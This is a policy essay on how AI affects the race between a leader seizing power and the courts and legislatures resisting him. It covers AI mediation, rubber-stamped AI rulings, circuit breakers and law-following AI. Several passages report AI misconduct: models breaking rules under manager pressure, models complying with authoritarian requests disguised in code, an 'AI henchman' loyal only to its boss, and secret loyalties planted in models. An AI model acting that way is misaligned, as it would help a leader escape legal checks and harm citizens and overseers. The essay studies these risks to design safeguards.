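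Large groups could gain more from AI mediation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests dividing a thousand people into a hundred tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in two further stages. At 15 minutes a stage, a protest movement could agree on its demands in 45 minutes. No human mediator could read a thousand opinions that quickly. However, the original trials used groups of no more than five, and it is not yet clear that a statement for a thousand people would be useful.

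Later experiments with live discussions have had mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a hiring task in which each member knew something the others didn't. In some groups, an AI facilitator that didn't know which candidate was best summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged early agreement. With the facilitator, 56.5 percent of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6 percent without it. Both sets of groups exchanged about as many messages and replied about as quickly, so the facilitator didn't shorten the discussion. It could still save time if groups that fail to agree have to meet again.

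That task had a correct answer, which political bargaining often lacks. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real money among charities. Participants preferred having AI facilitators, but the facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants said they felt more included, but participation in the transcripts was about as unequal as before. If a party leader chose a legislature's AI facilitator, the facilitator could influence a deal while making members feel heard.

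Reluctance to take part is another obstacle. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they already distrusted AI.

None of these experiments measured how long politicians with a great deal to lose would take to agree. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine relies on people stating their views sincerely, and they ask whether participants would act in good faith when the political stakes were real. In the 2024 trials, minorities made up 29 percent of a group on average, but their opinions were weighted at 36 percent in the revised statements. A party that noticed this would have reason to invent objections to pull the text its way.

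The machine could therefore help opposition parties that already want to act together but can't agree on the wording of a joint resolution. It would have done little to help the December 7, 2024 vote to impeach Yoon succeed, because most of his party stayed away for reasons that better wording would not have changed.

### Obedience and acceptance

Kolt distinguishes two reasons people follow the law. One is to avoid punishment, like the "bad man" imagined by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares only about material consequences. The other is that they think a rule is morally justified or that the right people made it in the right way, and they may then follow it even when nobody is watching.

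A leader seizing power can achieve a lot through punishment and physical control. If soldiers lock the parliament, members can't enter, whatever they think of the order. But a court commands no troops, so its ruling takes effect only if police, bankers and civil servants treat it as binding. They are more likely to do so if they expect colleagues and the public to support them.

This difference affects how much work each side can hand to AI. A leader can automate any step as long as it still produces the desired result. When DOGE sent its letters to grant recipients, the payments stopped even though McDonald had not typed his own signature. A court can automate a step only if the people who carry out its orders still accept the outcome. Suppose the president tells a colonel to keep the electoral commission's offices closed, and a court orders him to open them. If AI made the ruling, a nervous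 colonel can say he is waiting for a real judge, and the delay helps the president.

But leaders also need acceptance. Erdoğan and Correa probably would not have held referendums if obedience had been enough. Yoon had legal command of the army, yet his soldiers carried out their orders halfheartedly. His haste also left him no time to win over his own party. In Nepal, the shooting of protesters brought out larger crowds the next day. A leader who automates the government could create further resentment, because the German participants who rated automated decisions lower were judging public authorities, the kind of offices a leader would control.

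This reply is strong when a leader needs thousands of soldiers or must keep winning votes, but it weakens as AI replaces the people whose acceptance matters. Loyal military robots of the kind Forethought warns about would obey an order whether or not it was legitimate. Kolt also warns of "perfect enforcement", in which AI detects and punishes even the smallest offense. That could make civil disobedience impossible, and people who challenged a law might be punished before a court had heard them.

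A court needs people to accept its order on the day it rules, but a leader can seize the ministries now and hold a referendum six months later, once critics are in prison or off the air. The leader still needs legitimacy, but that need may constrain him too late to help the defenders unless soldiers or officials refuse orders at the start.

### When a signature becomes a rubber stamp

The obvious compromise is for AI to prepare a decision and a human to make it. Judges with JudgeGPT, for example, can use it to summarize a file or improve a draft. The court would save most of the reading and drafting time and still have a judge who could answer for the ruling. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest the public would accept such a decision almost as readily as one made without AI.

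Participants cared little about how carefully the human had reviewed the case, so a token review could make a bad automated decision look fair. Chen and colleagues call this "human-washing". A leader could do this as easily as a court could, by appointing a compliant official to sign whatever decrees the software produced.

A signature is a rubber stamp if the person would have signed almost anything. To avoid that, a judge needs enough time to find a mistake, access to the evidence behind the AI's summary, and the freedom to reject the draft. McDonald didn't have the evidence behind DOGE's reasons or, in practice, the final say, so his name on the letters didn't protect the grant recipients.

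Judges don't seem to follow software blindly. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, finds that AI tools have had a "modest or nonexistent" effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending still leaves the decision to the judge, while a finished ruling drafted by AI needs only approval, so it is probably easier to accept without scrutiny.

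The temptation to rubber-stamp AI-drafted rulings grows with the number of cases. Suppose AI drafts 100 rulings and five contain a serious mistake. A judge who spends half an hour on each ruling might find four of the mistakes, but the review would take 50 hours. Spending two minutes on each would take less than three and a half hours and might miss all five. When there is one decisive case, as in many coups, careful review takes only 28 extra minutes, and no court should skip it to save time. Rubber-stamping is much more likely when someone seizes power gradually, through hundreds of minor measures that reach the same few judges.

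Courts can reduce the risk that judges defer too readily to AI drafts. Judges could write down a provisional view before reading the AI's draft, so that a fluent argument is less likely to sway them. A court could also run drills with drafts that contain a deliberate error, to learn how often its judges catch it. Counting how often judges change real drafts would be less informative, because a good draft may need no changes.

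A president fighting a court order would try to find out whether the judge's review took two minutes or thirty, even though participants in an experiment may not care. If a leaked log showed that the judge opened the draft four minutes before signing it, the colonel outside the electoral commission would have his excuse after all.

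## Deciding in advance and slowing the executive

Judges and legislators can't hurry much in a crisis without making their decisions easier to dismiss. But they can do some of their deliberating months earlier, while nobody is trying to seize power. One way is an advance authorization, a rule agreed before a crisis that starts a response without a new decision. Lawmakers can also slow a seizure by requiring software to refuse unlawful orders or by requiring humans to carry out certain steps.

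### How a trading halt works

Stock exchanges have long used advance authorization. For most of the day in American markets, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. A 13 percent fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. The halts give traders time to find out what has happened. As *Who Can Say No?* points out, the exchanges wrote these rules in calm times, so nobody has to decide in a panic.

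*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes similar circuit breakers for AI agents, which are programs that act on their own. Monitoring software would watch for signs such as a sudden jump in transactions. It might first limit how many requests some agents can make, and in the worst case it would pause everything except essential work. Full operation would resume only after analysis identified the problem.

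A limit like this could have caught DOGE's cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants, since the agency had very rarely canceled any. But a limit on the agency's email would have missed most of the cancellation letters, because Fox sent them from outside its official email system. He would have found it harder to get around a payment system that kept paying grantees until an outside official had reviewed any batch of more than fifty cancellations.

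### Expiry, stays and triggers

Lawmakers can write advance authorization into law in at least three ways. The examples are invented.

| Rule | Example | What it changes in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | An emergency decree lapses after 30 days unless the legislature renews it | Shortens the response, because opponents need no majority |
| Automatic stay | A lawsuit by a dismissed election official suspends the dismissal until the first hearing | Delays the point of no return |
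| Preset trigger | If soldiers enter parliament uninvited, legislators meet at a second site | Shortens the response, because nobody has to decide to begin |

Rozenshtein suggests that American emergency declarations should expire after 30 or 60 days unless they are renewed. More than 40 national emergencies were in force when he spoke in October 2025. Under an expiry rule, the president would need to win votes to extend an emergency, so a divided legislature could end one by doing nothing. In the hypothetical legislative response, bargaining took 18 of the 30 days even with AI. With an expiry rule, the president would have to do that bargaining to keep the emergency in force.

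A thirty-day limit is far too long to stop a coup. Korean soldiers broke into the National Assembly's main building little more than two hours after Yoon declared martial law, so even the 48-hour limit that six parties later proposed would not have stopped them by itself. Expiry works better against a leader who keeps extending one emergency, though a loyal majority will renew the emergency each time. The powers also have to end in practice. Software that monitors bank transfers, for example, will keep running after the decree lapses unless its access to the data expires on the same day.

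American bankruptcy law has an automatic stay. When a debtor files, most creditors must stop collecting at once, before a judge has read the papers. Maryland's chief judge ordered a similar stay for detainees who filed petitions. But a stay stops lawful action just as easily. If any lawsuit could suspend any order, one person with a chatbot could hold up an elected government's whole program. A safer law would cover only a few acts, such as dismissing election officials or postponing a vote, and only the people directly affected or a set share of legislators could invoke it.

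### Where the comparison with exchanges fails

An exchange can tie a trading halt to a number that everyone can see, but no number measures how far a president has exceeded the constitution, so a law must name events instead, such as soldiers entering parliament. A leader can then stop just short of those events, perhaps by surrounding the building. Plotters might also rush to finish before the trigger is reached. Investors in China seemed to sell faster as prices approached the limit for a market-wide halt, so China suspended the halts in January 2016, after four days of trading.

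False alarms would also do much more harm than they do on an exchange. Suppose a country faces one attempted power seizure in fifty years, or about 2,600 weeks, and the trigger goes off wrongly in 1 percent of weeks. It would produce about 26 false alarms for every real attempt. A false alarm on an exchange halts trading for 15 minutes, but a country that kept freezing government payments would probably repeal the rule before it was needed. A sensitive trigger should therefore start only responses that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as calling legislators to a meeting, and freezing payments should require stronger evidence.

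An exchange also runs the computers on which people trade, so it can enforce a trading halt itself. A court has no such direct control over an army. Advance authorization can cut decision time to almost nothing, but police officers and bankers still have to choose whether to obey. They may find the choice easier if all the main parties agreed on the rule years earlier.

Whoever has the power to stop AI systems can also use it against people resisting a power seizure. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how, on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access didn't return until July 1. The government cited national security but disclosed no specific finding. Perez's account doesn't suggest that the government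 was trying to hurt political opponents, but a similar order during a power seizure could take away the tools that lawyers and reporters were using to respond.

The opposite failure is a stop that nobody uses. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. If any of 300 legislators can sound an alarm, each may wait for someone else to do it, so the law should also make one named person responsible. *Who Can Say No?* argues that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". Legislators could test theirs once a year with an unannounced session at midnight.

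### Software that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces officials who might have refused orders, engineers could try to make the AI refuse instead. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in sensitive government jobs should refuse illegal orders, and that governments should test them for this before using them. The alternative is what they call an AI henchman, which is loyal only to its boss and would follow the law only to keep the boss out of trouble. An injunction might not stop it if it could break the law without getting the boss caught. Human officials, unlike an AI, also have to worry about going to prison themselves.

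Law-following AI would slow a power seizure, because a leader whose orders it refused would have to find willing people or different software. If neither were available, the seizure might never become irreversible.

Such a system would need to find the relevant law before each important action, compare the order with it, and refuse or ask a lawyer when the answer was unclear. It would also have to recognize an illegal plan that someone had split into harmless-looking requests, such as one for legislators' home addresses and another for the capacity of an empty warehouse. Forethought notes that some misuse can be seen only over many sessions, and recommends that AI developers keep logs and review them afterwards.

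Current models are not reliable enough to be trusted to refuse illegal orders. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models and found that compliance with regulations varied by 46 percentage points between models under identical conditions. Demands from managers caused large failures in compliance, and putting the rule in a model's standing instructions did not prevent them. A leader giving an illegal order would apply the same kind of pressure. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), agents given neutral instructions obeyed websites' bans on automated copying less than 5 percent of the time. Those bans matter far less than a constitution, but the result suggests that models do not obey the law by default.

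Tests of whether models will help people gain power are also discouraging. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models for help in gaining power at someone else's expense. The models refused 23.6 percent of these requests on average, and 41.3 percent when a whole society would lose power. The requests named no illegal method, and the models answered without reasoning first, so the figures don't show how often they would help with a crime. Free Systems' *The Dictatorship Eval* asked for help with authoritarian projects. Some models refused direct requests, but all of them complied when the request was hidden in code.

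Using one model everywhere would add another risk. Suppose each of twenty human commanders has an independent 30 percent chance of refusing an illegal order. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or about 99.9 percent. If the same AI model replaced all twenty and always gave the same answer, the chance would fall to 30 percent. Forethought recommends using several independent AI developers for military systems, mainly to guard against secret loyalties. This would also make it less likely that every system accepted the same illegal order.

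### When the law is disputed

An AI system that always obeyed the law would still help with much of a gradual power seizure, because many of the steps are legal. After Turkey's 2010 referendum, for example, it would have prepared the president's appointments to the Constitutional Court. It would be a better safeguard against a leader who openly breaks the rules, as Yoon did when he ordered commanders to drag legislators out of the chamber.

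When the law is unclear, the software could predict how a court would rule. *Law-Following AI* considers this option appealing because it leaves the final word to human judges, but it lists difficulties. Many limits on a president never come before a court. The prediction would have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge or getting a pardon. In the United States, the president's lawyers can also issue legal interpretations that bind the whole executive branch. If the software accepted these interpretations, a president could make an order acceptable by having a lawyer write a memo. If it didn't, a company's training methods could override an elected president's reading of the law.

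A single court ruling might also change how every government system behaved. Enforcement would be extremely fast, but one judge would have enormous influence and become an obvious target for threats. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country, though this would take a little longer.

The software could ask human lawyers in every doubtful case. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, warn that doing this for every legal question would make AI agents far less efficient. That is a serious drawback in ordinary government, but in a power seizure the delay would help the defenders, at least if the lawyers were independent, because the leader would have to wait for each consultation.

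### Obeying courts and reporting to committees

O'Keefe and colleagues, in their research agenda on AI in the executive branch, ask whether engineers could make such AI obey court orders automatically. For example, courts could publish digitally signed orders. An agency's software would check the signature, work out which actions the order covered, stop them and send the court a record. This would speed up enforcement. Judges in Michigan often allowed days for a release, but software could send the instruction in seconds.

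It would work best for orders that stop something. Software can easily block a payment, but it can't reopen a closed office by itself. Anyone who stole a court's signing key could also halt lawful government work, so courts would need a quick way to cancel a forged order.

Courts can disagree as well. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, an appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Software built to follow court rulings would need rules for which ruling applied, and whoever wrote those rules would gain some of the judges' power.

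Automatic reporting would help defenders detect a plot sooner. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest real-time updates to congressional committees, and Forethought wants AI systems to alert independent bodies if anyone asks them for help with a coup. In the sixty-day plot that nobody noticed until day 55, an alert on day 20 would give the defenders forty days instead of five.

But the most important activity might be classified, and the executive could forbid the software to report it. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a less ambitious option, a separate AI auditor that would check the system without revealing sensitive information. A committee chair from the president's party might also ignore a warning. Forethought therefore wants legislators from all major parties to receive information about how governments and companies use AI. Some alerts could still be false alarms, because military planners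 have legitimate reasons to study coups, and a committee that received fifty alerts a week might stop reading them.

### An executive that changes its software

None of these safeguards helps if a leader can replace the AI with a more obedient one. The California ruling left the Pentagon free to replace Anthropic's AI, Claude, with another supplier's, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. The dispute began over Anthropic's restrictions on military use. Customers normally have that freedom to switch, but a leader could use it to get rid of a system that refused illegal orders. Rozenshtein notes that Meta can't stop the government from using Llama, because anyone can run it.

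*Law-Following AI* proposes several ways to make replacement harder. Legislators could ban untested AI from certain government jobs, and courts could treat its orders as void. Other agencies' software could be set to block interactions with it, and chips could be designed to run only certified agents. All of these measures except the chip design would depend on people or systems outside the leader's control.

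Replacing an army's software could also warn the defenders. If buying, testing and installing the new software took three months, legislators would have that long to ask why, but an overnight switch would leave them almost no time. Forethought adds that some leaders may try to seize power only when they see an easy opportunity, so a safeguard can prevent attempts even if a determined leader could remove it.

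### Better tools for the other branches

The executive seems to be ahead in using AI. Rozenshtein says that federal uses of generative AI rose ninefold in one year, and that the Defense Department awarded $800 million in AI contracts in July 2025. By contrast, fewer than a quarter of the federal judges who answered the December 2025 survey used AI weekly or daily, and a fifth of state legislative staff reported using it by the end of 2024. These figures measure different things, so they suggest a gap but don't show its size.

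O'Keefe and colleagues raise the idea of "differential acceleration", which means improving AI for the courts and Congress faster than for the executive. Rozenshtein would expand AI expertise at the Congressional Research Service and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions until 1995. He would also give courts their own AI experts and have an inspector general with access to classified systems oversee the executive's AI. He concedes that inspectors may grow too close to the agencies they oversee, and that legislators who understand the technology may still defer to the president.

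Better tools shorten only the office work in a response. If the defenders' tools make office work twice as fast, the hypothetical 30-day response takes 20 days. If the executive's tools make it twenty times as fast, matching them would cut the response to 11 days. Only one of those days would be office work, so even better software would save little. Courts and legislatures therefore gain more from not falling far behind the executive than from getting ahead of it.

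Finding secret loyalties is an exception, because auditors may need AI nearly as capable as the system they inspect. Forethought recommends giving independent auditors full access to a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the code that trained it. An audit that found a hidden loyalty before an army installed the system could lead to detection years earlier.

Forethought would make AI for political strategy widely available, including to all parties, so that no leader had exclusive access. It would restrict military AI, since wider access could help terrorists or foreign enemies, but would have several government bodies oversee it. An opposition party would therefore have to rely on those overseers for protection from military AI, the kind most dangerous to it.

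Courts and legislatures also need tools that the executive can't switch off. They could keep an open model on their own computers as a backup, even if it is less capable than the best commercial one. They would have to train people to use it before a crisis, as the experience of Pakistan's judges suggests.

### Keeping human steps on purpose

Rozenshtein suggests that friction within the bureaucracy may be "a feature, not a bug". Reformers usually try to remove sign-offs and notice periods, but AI can't shorten a wait that the law requires. In the invented race, the fastest seizure took 4.35 days and the response took 11. If the law required seven days' public notice before the dismissal of election officials took effect, the seizure would take 11.35 days. The response would then finish about eight hours before the seizure, and the public notice would let it begin on the first day.

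The delay works only if somebody refuses to act until it has passed. Soldiers staging a coup won't wait a week, but a payroll office might refuse to remove the officials before the notice period ends. Forethought also proposes that orders to military AI pass through several officials or require approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto. That would also slow a seizure, unless the leader had already chosen everyone who had to sign.

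Requiring too many human steps would make government worse at its ordinary work. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 benefit decisions a day and an official must spend two minutes approving each one. The reviews would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 full-time staff, and officials would soon approve many cases without really checking them. If three officials each spent half an hour on each of twenty major orders a year, the reviews would take only 30 hours a year. Human steps are therefore best kept for the few decisions that could weaken a check on power.

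Requiring several people to approve an order can also be dangerous in a real emergency. In Rozenshtein's scenario of an attack on the power grid, waiting for three signatures could let the attackers cause a blackout. The law could let software block the attack immediately but require people to approve any order aimed at a court, a legislature or an electoral commission, since few emergencies require a president to dismiss election officials within an hour. A leader might still claim that domestic opponents were part of the attack, so any emergency exception should expire within a day or two unless the legislature confirms it.

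Slow government can also lead people to give the executive more power, as twentieth-century legislatures did over the economy. If required approvals delayed flood relief for weeks, voters might welcome a leader who promised to abolish all such approvals, including the ones that protected elections.

Officials could have the power to pause an order briefly instead of vetoing it permanently. *Who Can Say No?* describes the cord on a Toyota production line that lets any worker stop the factory, and the rule that nobody may punish them for pulling it. If McDonald had been able to hold the grant cancellations for three days without risking his job, he might have asked how DOGE had chosen which grants to cancel. The paper also recommends that a named person be responsible for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. That would help courts know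 whom to question, though it might not slow a leader who expected to control the courts.

A president can veto new limits on presidential power, and Rozenshtein doubts that Congress could override the veto. Forethought hopes people will agree to limits while they don't know who will be in a position to seize power, since they all have reason to want protection. Legislators could create some of that uncertainty by passing rules that take effect only after the next election. Even so, South Korea's parties failed to pass their 48-hour limit less than two years after soldiers broke into the Assembly.
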